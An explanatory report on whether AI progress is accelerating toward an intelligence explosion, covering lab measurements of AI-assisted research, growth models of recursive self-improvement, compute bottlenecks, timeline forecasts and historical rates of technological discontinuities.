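# Is AI progress compounding toward a phase shift? The evidence, the timeline forecasts and what institutions plan for

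## What a phase shift in AI progress would mean

Researchers track AI progress by scoring each new model on tests and drawing a trend line through the scores. A phase shift would be a lasting change from the pace those lines show. By late 2026, several AI companies and many researchers thought such a change was close or already under way, because AI now does part of the work of building better AI. Others expected fast but steady growth, or growth that runs into limits.

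The companies' evidence comes from their own work. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI wrote that coding agents (AI systems that write and run software with little supervision) were "meaningfully accelerating research progress", though people still set the priorities and judged the results. Anthropic, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, described AI as taking over more of the work of building AI. In an outside audit, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at roughly twice its earlier rate.

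Most sceptics grant that AI helps to build AI. The technologist Ramez Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, grants this in his first line, then calculates that the feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. Nathan Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, expected a year or more of rapid progress but no runaway. In September 2026, responding to speculation about a chart of how far Anthropic had automated its research, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan distinguished between handing tasks to AI, automating those tasks, automating the whole research process, speeding up progress and setting off an explosion. He didn't think the chart implied that an explosion was close. He expects that "it won't be a phase change" even if well-specified tasks are completely automated, because people will still slow the work between them.

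So the disagreement is mostly about speed and scale. The philosopher Dan Williams points out in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026) that each of the big claims about AI combines a view about direction with one about speed and scale. People can easily agree on the direction but disagree about the scale and differ by decades on the timing.

### Three claims under one name

Exponential growth in AI progress, in which every doubling takes the same time, is a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic axis. Each step up that axis multiplies the quantity by the same factor. People who talk about a phase shift may mean any of three changes to that line.

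One kind of phase shift is a jump, in which a single system lands far above the trend. If a quantity doubles every four months and a new model arrives at four times the expected level, the model is eight months early. The lasting effect depends on the models that follow. If they improve at the old rate from the new level, they also arrive eight months early, but the pace of progress hasn't changed. If they stall until the old trend catches up, the lead was temporary.

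A phase shift could also mean a faster steady rate, where the line bends once and then runs straight again. Establishing this takes enough models after the bend to show that the new slope holds. There is already a decent candidate in METR's time horizon, which the podcast host Rob Wiblin reviews in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* The time horizon is the length of software task, measured in skilled human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. It doubled every seven months until the middle of 2024 and every four months after that, so yearly growth rose from about 3.3-fold to eightfold. But a bend like this can happen without a feedback loop. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and traced it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before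 they answer. People invented that method, and an invention can speed up progress once without causing further acceleration.

The strongest claim is that AI progress sustains its own acceleration, because better AI does more of the research that produces better AI. A shrinking doubling time is necessary evidence for this but far from sufficient, since a company can get the same curve by continually hiring people and buying chips. Better evidence would also show AI doing a growing share of the research, and progress still accelerating after accounting for the extra people and chips.

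The loop is usually called recursive self-improvement, but the term can refer to different claims. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical paper from the research group Forethought, applies it even when humans do nearly all the work and even when the gains quickly fizzle out. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), the critic Eryk Salvaggio asks what, if anything, the "self" refers to. In Forethought's broad usage, recursive self-improvement has plainly begun, but that doesn't imply that an intelligence explosion will follow.

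A single model's results can't show which of these stories is right. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, by Benjamin Todd, gives four possible explanations for why Anthropic's Mythos came in above trend in 2026. Anthropic had been behind on the index in question and may have caught up. It may have made an unusually large, unrepeatable increase in training compute (Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which hints at a model about five times larger). AI may have been picking up general skills that would keep speeding up progress on tests of long tasks. Or Anthropic's researchers may have become so much more productive that a feedback loop had started, which Todd doubted. If either of the first two explanations is right, Mythos was at most a one-time jump, whereas the last two predict that later models will keep pulling away from the old trend.

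### Why early data barely help

A short equation covers most of the shapes that growth can take. Let *A* stand for AI capability, and suppose that

dA/dt = k·Aʳ

where *k* is a constant and *r* fixes how strongly present capability feeds into further gains. With *r* = 0, growth is linear. Between 0 and 1 it beats linear growth but falls short of exponential. At exactly 1 it is exponential. Above 1 it is superexponential, with each doubling quicker than the one before, and the curve heads for a vertical asymptote, a date at which the equation gives an infinite value. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* adds a class that this equation misses: growth that eventually outruns every exponential and yet stays finite at every date. "Superexponential" therefore needn't mean "infinite by Tuesday".

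Suppose an AI has a time horizon of one hour. That horizon might double every four months, or the first doubling might take four months and each later one 10% less time than the one before.

| Months from start | Every doubling takes 4 months | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 8 | 4 hours | 4.3 hours |
| 12 | 8 hours | 10.4 hours |
| 16 | 16 hours | 29 hours |
| 24 | 64 hours | 415 hours |
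| 36 | 512 hours | 3.8 million hours |

After eight months the two worlds differ by less than a tenth, far too little to detect when measuring time horizons, but after two years they differ by a factor of more than six. In the second world the doublings take 4, 3.6, 3.24 months and so on, an infinite series that sums to 40 months. This corresponds to an *r* of only about 1.15 in the equation above, so feedback slightly stronger than in the exponential case is enough to produce the absurd bottom row.

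*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* says of all such models that something will probably stop the real process before the asymptote, so the bottom row isn't believable. Growth that meets a ceiling traces an S-curve, which is steep in the middle and flat at the top. The standard version multiplies the exponential rate by (1 − A/M), where *M* is the ceiling. When *A* is 1% of *M*, that factor is 0.99, and the slowdown is too small to notice. A quantity that starts at 1% of the ceiling and initially doubles about every four months grows 7.5-fold in a year, compared with eightfold under pure exponential growth and 10.4-fold in the table's accelerating case. With noisy data and a year's worth of models, a coming plateau, steady exponential growth and an explosion can all look alike.

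Progress that looks exponential could still be close to a ceiling, so the trend alone doesn't show that a phase shift is coming. Every exponential eventually levels off, but this doesn't rule out a phase shift, because the ceiling could be far above today's systems. If it is thousands of times higher, the phase shift would come before the plateau.

Measuring progress by time horizons, the length of tasks an AI can complete, adds to the difficulty. An AI that can finish a month-long project may need few extra skills for a year-long one, in which case time horizons would shoot up even if AI were not speeding up AI research. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reports strong disagreement over how much of this effect to expect, and says that the answer can lead to vastly different predictions.

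### Where the idea comes from

I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, published the original argument in 1965. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, and there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Good's reasoning establishes a feedback loop but not how strong it would be. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, even increasingly capable designers may make smaller and smaller improvements.

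Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, popularised the phrase "recursive self-improvement" in the 2000s. In 2008 he and the economist Robin Hanson debated the idea at length on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky thought a single project could develop an AI able to rewrite its own thinking, which might then outgrow the rest of the world very quickly. Hanson replied that progress comes from many innovations spread across many firms, which copy and trade with one another, so no one project would get so far ahead. He didn't rule out enormous acceleration, but he expected the whole economy to share in it.

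Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2018 that AI takeoff would be gradual. He reasoned that before anyone builds an AI with an extreme impact, someone will build a slightly worse one with a slightly smaller impact, and people will put it to work. His test for a gradual takeoff was whether world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. The world economy has lately taken more than 20 years to double, so a takeoff could be gradual, in the sense of having no jump, and still be very fast. The term "slow takeoff", which people use for Christiano's position, obscures this. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Christiano said in November 2026 that very rapid progress was on course to come very soon.

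### Faster at what?

Many forecasting models use effective compute, which is the computing power used to train an AI model multiplied by the efficiency gains from better algorithms. A company that trains with ten times the compute, on algorithms three times as efficient, raises its effective compute thirtyfold. AI that does research can feed back into progress faster through algorithms than through computing power, because it might find a better algorithm within a month, while adding chips requires factories and power stations that take years to build.

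Labour uplift is how many times faster researchers or engineers work with AI than without it. People often estimate it from the quantity of code, which is risky. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, notes that this doesn't mean they did eight times as much research, since coding is only part of the job. Every model he tried for estimating uplift still put it above two. That result assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as it used to be, and some of his colleagues disagree with his modelling.

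Making researchers more productive doesn't speed up progress by the same factor, because research also needs computing power for experiments, and faster workers soon run short of chips. Suppose, for illustration, that with a fixed stock of chips, progress rises with the square root of labour. Then 1.7 times the progress takes about 2.9 times the labour. This is why Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) stress in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a 1.7-fold speed-up in overall progress is much more significant than employees being 1.7 times as productive. A headline saying that AI has made a company "twice as fast" could mean either that its overall progress has doubled or that its employees are twice as productive.

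### Forecasts of what, and how sure?

Much of the disagreement about dates arises because forecasters are predicting different events. Surveys of AI researchers have asked when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which the surveys call human-level machine intelligence, and when machines will be able to do the same for every occupation. Respondents to the 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts put the second many decades later than the first, even though the two sound nearly identical. An expert forecast is therefore ambiguous unless it is quoted with the question the experts were answering.

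The AI Futures Project, the group of forecasters to which Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead belong, uses narrower milestones and defines them by a choice that a company would make:

- **Automated coder:** the company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.
- **Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR):** the company would sooner rely on AI researchers alone than have a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.
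- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI:** AI beats top human experts at virtually all tasks, and so could automate all white-collar work.

An automated coder could exist while people still choose every experiment, so it might bring only a faster but steady rate of progress. SAR is the milestone closest to Good's loop. But a company could prefer AI researchers for their speed and number even if they were worse than the best humans at picking good problems, and whether progress would then keep accelerating depends on the bottlenecks. OpenAI's "automated research intern", a goal the company says it has met, falls well short of SAR. It carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. All of these milestones could be reached without any change outside the laboratory.

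A timeline forecast spreads probability over many years, and the date people quote is usually the median, by which the forecaster gives the event a 50% chance of having happened. The best-known example of confusion between the median and the most likely year involves *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario of explosive progress. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year, while their medians were somewhat later. The median can fall after the most likely year because the probability trails off slowly into the distant future. Two people can also share a median of 2032 while one gives the event a 20% chance before 2029 and the other gives it 2%, and only the first has an urgent reason to prepare now.

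Small changes in inputs can also move median forecasts a long way. In Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. One reason was that he cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, so every ten remaining doublings now take 40 months instead of 55. Another was that he lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, which alone removes about 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the new pace.

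## Growth models of AI that improves AI

Better AI software gives a company more research effort, because AI now does part of the research. But each improvement uses up an idea, and the ideas that remain are usually harder to find. Whether AI progress can keep accelerating by itself depends on which effect is stronger. The economist Charles Jones proposed an equation for these two effects in 1995. It can explain why economic growth stayed roughly steady through the 20th century while the number of researchers grew exponentially.

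### The growth equation

Let *A* stand for the level of AI software and *R* for research effort. In the standard model,

growth rate of A = k · R^λ · A^(−β)

where *k* is a constant. The exponent λ describes how well research effort adds up. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make software grow twice as fast. At λ = 0.6 they make it grow only 1.5 times as fast, because people duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. At β = 0.5, each doubling of *A* cuts the growth rate by 29% unless research effort rises to compensate.

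With a fixed number of human researchers, the growth rate can only fall. If AI instead does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling the software's efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers those chips can run. *R* then rises in proportion to *A*, and the growth rate becomes k · A^(λ−β). Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β.

Economists usually express this condition as a ratio, r = λ/β, which has to exceed 1. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, explains *r* as the number of times software doubles when the cumulative research effort behind it doubles. (The exponent in dA/dt = k·Aʳ is a different quantity, here equal to 1 + λ − β, but both exceed 1 exactly when λ > β.) When *r* is above 1, each doubling of software takes less than twice as much work as the last one, so a doubled workforce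 finishes it sooner.

Suppose the first doubling takes six months.

| λ | β | r | Each doubling's length relative to the last | Length of tenth doubling | Time to a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.93 | 3.2 months | 3.7 years |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.71 | 8 days | 1.7 years |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 1.15 | 21 months | 10 years |

The top and bottom rows differ only in β, and any value above 0.6 would make progress slow down instead of accelerate. After a year, software has improved 4.2-fold in the top row and 3.7-fold in the bottom row, which is still a small difference.

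Progress accelerates only if *r* is above 1, and how abruptly it accelerates depends on the difference between λ and β. By the time software has improved a thousandfold, its growth rate has only doubled in the top row but has risen 32-fold in the middle row.

Taken literally, the equation gives infinite software after seven and a half years in the top row and after 20.5 months in the middle one, which nobody expects. The equation treats feedback as continuous, but a company has to build an AI system before that system can help build the next. As *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out, reaching infinity by a finite date would take infinitely many rounds of improvement, so the rounds would have to shorten quickly. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 of a year, and so on, shorten quickly enough to add up to two years, but rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, and so on, have no finite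 total. If no round can take less than, say, a week, software stays finite at every date, no matter how much each round achieves.

### The jump before the feedback

When AI takes over all the research, *R* jumps, which speeds up progress whatever the value of *r*. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates how large the new workforce could be. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day, and AI models use about 500,000 tokens on a research task that would take a person a working day. That is equivalent to 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten.

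This assumes that expert-level AI costs no more to run than today's models, which may be false at first. Forethought considers the possibility that early systems need thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of an expert's. Ten million copies would then do the work of a few thousand people.

Eth and Davidson roughly guess that software would go from doubling every six months to every month or two. In one case they work through, the first doubling takes a month and *r* is only 0.7, so each doubling takes 35% longer than the last. Software still improves about 30-fold in a bit under a year. Most people who aren't economists would probably call that first year a phase shift, even though economists would say the feedback loop fizzles out.

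### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate *r* by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. If efficiency doubles every year and research effort doubles every two years, *r* is 2. The hard part is deciding what to count as efficiency and effort.

Eth and Davidson gathered Epoch AI's estimates of *r* for several kinds of software. The central values were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard type of optimisation problem), 1.4 for computer vision, 1.6 for reinforcement learning (in which software learns by trial and error) and 3.5 for programs that test whether a logical formula can be true. Efficiency figures mostly leave out improvements made after the main training run, and they also leave out new capabilities, so Eth and Davidson allowed for up to a doubling of *r* for each omission. This gave them a best guess of 1 to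 4, which they cut to between 0.5 and 2 because computing power grew during the period the data cover but does not grow in the scenario they modelled. All these adjustments are judgement calls, and they are about as large as the estimates themselves.

Later work put error bars on several of these figures. *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) measures research effort by the number of papers published in a field. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses staff growth at AI companies instead, and looks mainly at how much compute AI models need to run, since that determines how many AI researchers a stock of chips can support. It also cites the chess estimate, which has a standard error of 0.15, from a 2024 survey of methods by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho.

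| Type of software | Central estimate of r | Range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 (95%) | Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 (90%) | Epoch AI, in Forethought |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 (90%) | Ho and Whitfill |
| Language models, training | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 (90%) | Ho and Whitfill |
| Language models, mainly running costs | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 (95%) | Tadepalli |

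Only one of these ranges lies entirely above 1, and it depends heavily on how research effort is measured. Papers on language processing are a poor measure of the effort behind language models, which also use ideas from other fields. Residual connections, for example, a standard component of these models, owe a lot to work in computer vision. Ho and Whitfill also tried measuring effort by OpenAI's growth in staff and computing power since late 2022. Their inputs for that method give an *r* of about 0.96, half the other estimate and below 1. Including academic research, where staff and computing power have probably grown more slowly, would raise it.

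Forecasts of how fast an explosion would be are even more sensitive. Chan and colleagues averaged Ho and Whitfill's parameters across three fields and got λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. If software starts out doubling every 4.5 months, each doubling takes 76% as long as the last, and progress becomes ten times faster within about a year and a half. But a λ above 1 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. Economists normally assume that it less than doubles the rate, because extra researchers get in each other's way. If λ is 0.6 and *r* stays the same, the tenfold speed-up takes about three years.

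### The feedback today

Those estimates describe a future in which AI does all the research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether the feedback is already strong enough while people still do much of the work. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single scale.

By their figures, doubling effective compute adds about 4.5 points to a model's ECI score, and the return to research is about 1. For progress to sustain itself, a 4.5-point gain would therefore have to double research productivity, which works out to roughly 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research roughly 15% more productive.

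The real gain seems to be smaller. Opus 4.8 is 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit from AI for engineers. Anthropic staff have since reported that AI makes them four times as productive. If that is right, productivity rises about 9% per point, and the feedback is a little over half as strong as it needs to be. But Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely an overestimate. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of between 1.4-fold and twofold, which would make the feedback only 14% to 28% as strong as it needs to be. This is not far from the five- to tenfold shortfall that Ramez Naam calculated.

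The 9% is also an average over a period in which AI went from barely useful for research to very useful, so the latest point of ECI may be worth more than 9%. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that progress isn't yet self-sustaining but could become so soon.

### When experiments need compute

If AI multiplies the number of researchers while the stock of chips for experiments stays fixed, how much does research effort rise?

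The gentlest assumption that still gives compute a role is what economists call a Cobb–Douglas form:

R = K^γ · L^(1−γ)

Here *K* is the compute available for experiments, *L* is labour (human or AI) and γ is compute's share of research spending, which Ho and Whitfill put at about two-thirds. At that share, with compute fixed, a thousand times as much labour gives only ten times the research effort. More labour always helps, but research accelerates only if (1 − γ) · r > 1. That requires *r* to exceed 3, and all the central estimates in the table are well below 3.

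Labour and compute may instead be poor substitutes, so that a fixed stock of chips puts a ceiling on research effort however much labour is added. Economists measure how easily one replaces the other with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages, companies use σ% more of it per worker. Cobb–Douglas is the case where σ = 1, and the ceiling exists when σ is below 1.

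In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson calculates that with a σ of about 0.83, even an unlimited supply of arbitrarily capable AI researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. This assumes that spending is split evenly between compute and labour. With the two-thirds share for compute, the same formula gives a maximum speed-up of less than eightfold, and with a one-third share, about 240-fold. Even an eightfold speed-up would be a huge change, but it would be a one-time jump, and progress would slow again as ideas got harder to find.

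Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure σ in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They collected data on staff, wages, compute and compute prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations that each covered one company in one year. They looked at how companies changed their mix of compute and staff as the relative price of the two changed.

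Their first specification uses raw computing power and gives a σ of 2.58, which makes compute and labour good substitutes. An explosion is then possible if *r* exceeds 1. Their second uses the number of experiments a company could run at close to the scale of its largest models, and gives −0.10. The theory rules out a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find over time, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

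The two results conflict because they use different prices for compute. Wages made up a shrinking share of research spending over the decade. The first result uses the price of a unit of computing, which fell sharply relative to wages, and so implies that companies were replacing expensive people with cheap compute. The second uses the price of a near-full-scale experiment, which rose faster than wages because the largest training runs grew so quickly. It implies that companies kept spending more on experiments as they became more expensive, presumably because they couldn't do without them.

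The data can't show which reading is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of full-scale experiments constant, and they admit that the second estimate "could be badly wrong" as a result. The ratio is also doubtful, because Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research compute in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. The first result is not very robust either, because σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the threshold, when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently.

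The most important factor is how large the experiments have to be. Forethought argues that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for an experiment of a given size, so a fixed stock of chips can run more and more of them. This argument holds if small experiments are informative enough. There is some evidence that they are, since OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute.

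But if researchers have to test ideas at a fixed fraction of full scale, better algorithms don't let them run more experiments, because companies use the same efficiency gains to build more capable full-scale models. Being able to extrapolate from models a thousandth of the size would allow a thousand times as many experiments, but that is a one-time gain. AI would have to keep getting better at extrapolating from small models to keep escaping the bottleneck.

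### Tasks that resist automation

If AI does 90% of research and people do the rest, the human work may limit overall progress. Tadepalli builds this into the growth equation by splitting research into many tasks, some of which only people can do. Even with unlimited AI labour, automating 90% of the tasks raises research output at most tenfold if the tasks can't substitute for each other at all. If they can partly substitute, with an elasticity of 0.61 (a value from an Epoch AI model), the limit is about 370-fold. Because there is a limit in both cases, the automated share has to keep rising for the gains to continue.

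Tadepalli therefore derives two conditions for an explosion. Efficiency must improve fast enough to supply more AI labour, and capability must improve fast enough to keep shrinking the share of work that only people can do. Improving capability alone just spreads the same AI labour over more tasks.

The first condition depends on the return to efficiency, the *r* of 1.07 in the table. For the second, Tadepalli starts from the growth of time horizons and estimates that each doubling automates 60% of the work that people still have to do. He attributes only 46% of that growth to better software, because some of it came from extra computing power. His central estimate of the resulting return is 3.45, well above 1, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22. Automation therefore seems to be the easier condition to meet, and efficiency has the lower return in 80% of his simulations.

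That is a decent reply to the objection, but it assumes that the length of a task determines whether AI can do it. The estimate of how research work is spread across task lengths comes from 96 METR tasks that skilled people completed while being timed. Choosing a research direction may be hard for AI for reasons that have little to do with how many hours it takes. If so, time horizons could keep doubling while people still chose the research directions.

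Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar problem on the software side. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if AI makes that process free, the total cost only halves. The result would be what they call a growth spurt, in which progress speeds up for a while and then stalls until AI can improve the other process too.

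AI could also improve faster in fields where it can get data quickly. In mathematics and programming, it can generate its own attempts and check them quickly, but in biology it may have to wait for slow and costly experiments. AI research looks more like mathematics and programming, so AI could keep getting better at AI research without making comparable progress on most other work.

### Time, scale and physical limits

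**Training takes time.** The largest training runs can last three months or more, and AI researchers can't use a model until it has finished training, however many of them there are. Forethought replies that companies could use part of their efficiency gains to shorten training. If efficiency improves 30-fold, a company could cut a run to a third of its length and still train a model with ten times as much effective compute. It could also keep improving existing models without retraining them. Eth and Davidson conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion but not prevent it. This seems right if runs can keep getting shorter. If they can't go below a month, there can be at most 12 newly trained generations a year, although each could still be a large improvement.

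**Some algorithms need scale.** Many of the best algorithms help much more in large training runs than in small ones. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Hans Gundlach and others that pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, becomes 2.5 times as efficient each year at the largest scale but only 1.5 times as efficient at small scale. They also give an extreme example in which capability equals min(*A*, *T*) · *T*, where *T* is training compute. If *A* and *T* are both 100, capability is 10,000. If better algorithms raise *A* to 1,000 but compute stays the same, capability is still 10,000.

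If reality is anything like this, past estimates of *r* are too high, because they credit researchers with gains that depended on growing compute. Cunningham and colleagues offer another explanation, that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large scales because companies kept scaling up and those were the ones worth looking for. With a fixed stock of chips, researchers would look for different algorithms, and nobody knows how many there are to find.

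**Software can only improve so far on a given chip.** As it approaches that limit, *r* must fall below 1. Some kinds of improvement have little room left, since code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can get at most twice as fast. Eth and Davidson think the overall room is large, because the first AI systems able to do all AI research will probably need far more computation to train than a human brain uses between birth and adulthood. This comparison suggests that much more efficient learning is possible, but not that AI researchers could find it quickly.

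How far software can improve before it hits a limit matters as much as *r* does. If it can improve only a thousandfold, progress with *r* = 1.2 and λ = 0.6 never exceeds twice its starting speed. In a follow-up, Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one.

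### What the models can establish

The models show that an intelligence explosion doesn't require full automation. In Tadepalli's model, people always do some of the work, but an explosion can still happen if their share shrinks fast enough. Full automation wouldn't guarantee an explosion either, because *r* might be below 1 or compute might run short.

Turning this into a probability is much harder. When Tadepalli drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, both of his conditions held in 49% of the draws. He warns that this isn't the probability of an explosion, because the result depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs, and the model leaves out compute for experiments. Including it could only make an explosion harder to reach.

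The equation also may not apply to an intelligence explosion at all. Economists developed it for economies in which the number of researchers grows by a few per cent a year, whereas an intelligence explosion would multiply that number many times within months. With infinitely many researchers, the equation predicts infinite progress in five minutes, even though experiments take time to run. And since *A* usually measures efficiency, the equation accounts for AI researchers becoming more numerous but not for them becoming smarter. Ho and Whitfill point out that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, would have little effect on the world. Greater intelligence could make the feedback much stronger than the estimates of *r* imply, but hardly any data exist on how much.

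The models are most useful for deciding what to measure. In Tadepalli's simulations, the rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion happens, and the other five inputs together account for 24%. An explosion never happens in the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency rates, but it happens in 85% of those with the fastest fifth. Published estimates of the rate differ by a factor of ten.

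AI companies have most of the missing data. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets to see how much their progress depends on compute. Because that would be expensive, Cunningham and colleagues also suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both doubled.

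## How often progress has jumped, in past technologies and in AI

Growth models describe how AI progress could accelerate, but not how often technologies break with their trends. The best-known attempt to measure this is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last updated substantially in 2020. It looked for discontinuities in 38 trends across about 21 fields, from the height of buildings to the strength of explosives. A discontinuity is a single advance far above what the earlier trend predicted for that date.

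### Counting jumps in years

AI Impacts measures a jump by how many years early it arrived. For example, if a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, a new machine that reaches 800 is 95 years early. The 200-unit gain would normally have taken 100 years but took five. The group records jumps of more than ten years and calls those of at least 100 years large. It also judges whether each jump is robust, meaning that no plausible continuation of the old trend would have reached the new point.

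The size of a jump, measured in years of progress at the earlier rate, depends heavily on the shape assumed for the earlier trend. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes how explosives went from half the strength of TNT to twice its strength, weight for weight, over about a thousand years. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT. If the trend is treated as exponential, strength doubled twice in those thousand years, and the further 11 doublings to reach nuclear weapons would have taken more than 5,500 years at the same pace (AI Impacts' own estimate is about 7,000). If explosives had instead been improving by a fixed amount each year, the same increase would have taken three million years.

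AI Impacts counted 88 jumps of more than ten years across 20 of the 38 trends. Only 20 of those jumps were robust, because many of the earlier trends were too irregular to extrapolate. Ten events produced a jump that was both large and robust.

| Event | What jumped | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern*, 1850s | Size of ships | About 400 |
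| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of bridge spans | Over 100 |
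| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Strength of explosives by weight | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The ceramic superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Some of these jumps came from gradual progress crossing a threshold. The Wright brothers' 1903 aircraft flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the record-holding ocean liner in 1909. If it had had the range to cross the Atlantic, it would have been only six years ahead of the ships. But no plane had the range until 1919, and by then planes were so much faster that the first non-stop crossing was about four times as fast as the best liner. The speed of Atlantic crossings could jump without a jump in either the speed or the range of planes.

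The intercontinental missile is an even clearer case. A missile that coasts for most of its flight has to travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic at all, and the previous record for the crossing was 288 knots. Grace points out that anyone watching rockets improve could have forecast that the record would jump once they were powerful enough to make the crossing.

Some of these jumps were isolated bursts, while others began a lasting period of faster progress, something like a phase shift. Egyptian pyramids grew from 62.5 metres to 146.5 metres within about a century, and then nobody built anything taller for nearly 4,000 years. In contrast, the record temperature for superconductors had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year, and after the 1987 discovery it rose by 5.7 kelvin a year. The printing press also brought a lasting change, with the doubling time for book production in Western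 Europe falling from 104 years to 43.

The *Great Eastern* is a large jump only if ships are expected to grow linearly or exponentially. Warships had been growing superexponentially, and the *Great Eastern* was just 11 to 13 years ahead of that trend. Extrapolated, the trend reached infinite ship size in the late 1860s, but by Grace's account nobody built a ship larger than the *Great Eastern* for about 40 years.

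### What the base rate is worth for AI

AI Impacts found large, robust jumps in 12 of the 38 trends, or 32%. It chose trends that it thought might contain jumps, so it treats its figures as a loose upper bound for technology in general. It may also have missed some jumps, since it studied several trends over short periods. *A prior for technological discontinuities* reports a separate check of 50 technologies, 12 of which seemed to have had a big jump. If closer study confirmed a third of those, the rate would be 4 in 50, or 8%, and the essay suggests that even this may be too high.

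Most progress in AI Impacts' collection of trends was gradual. Large, robust jumps account for 14% of progress on average, even in trends picked for being jumpy. Neither of the two AI trends had a jump of more than ten years' worth of progress. One was the rating of the best chess program between 1984 and 2018. The other was the error rate in an image-recognition contest that the neural network AlexNet won in 2012, starting the boom in deep learning. AI Impacts had only two earlier years of data to compare AlexNet's result with.

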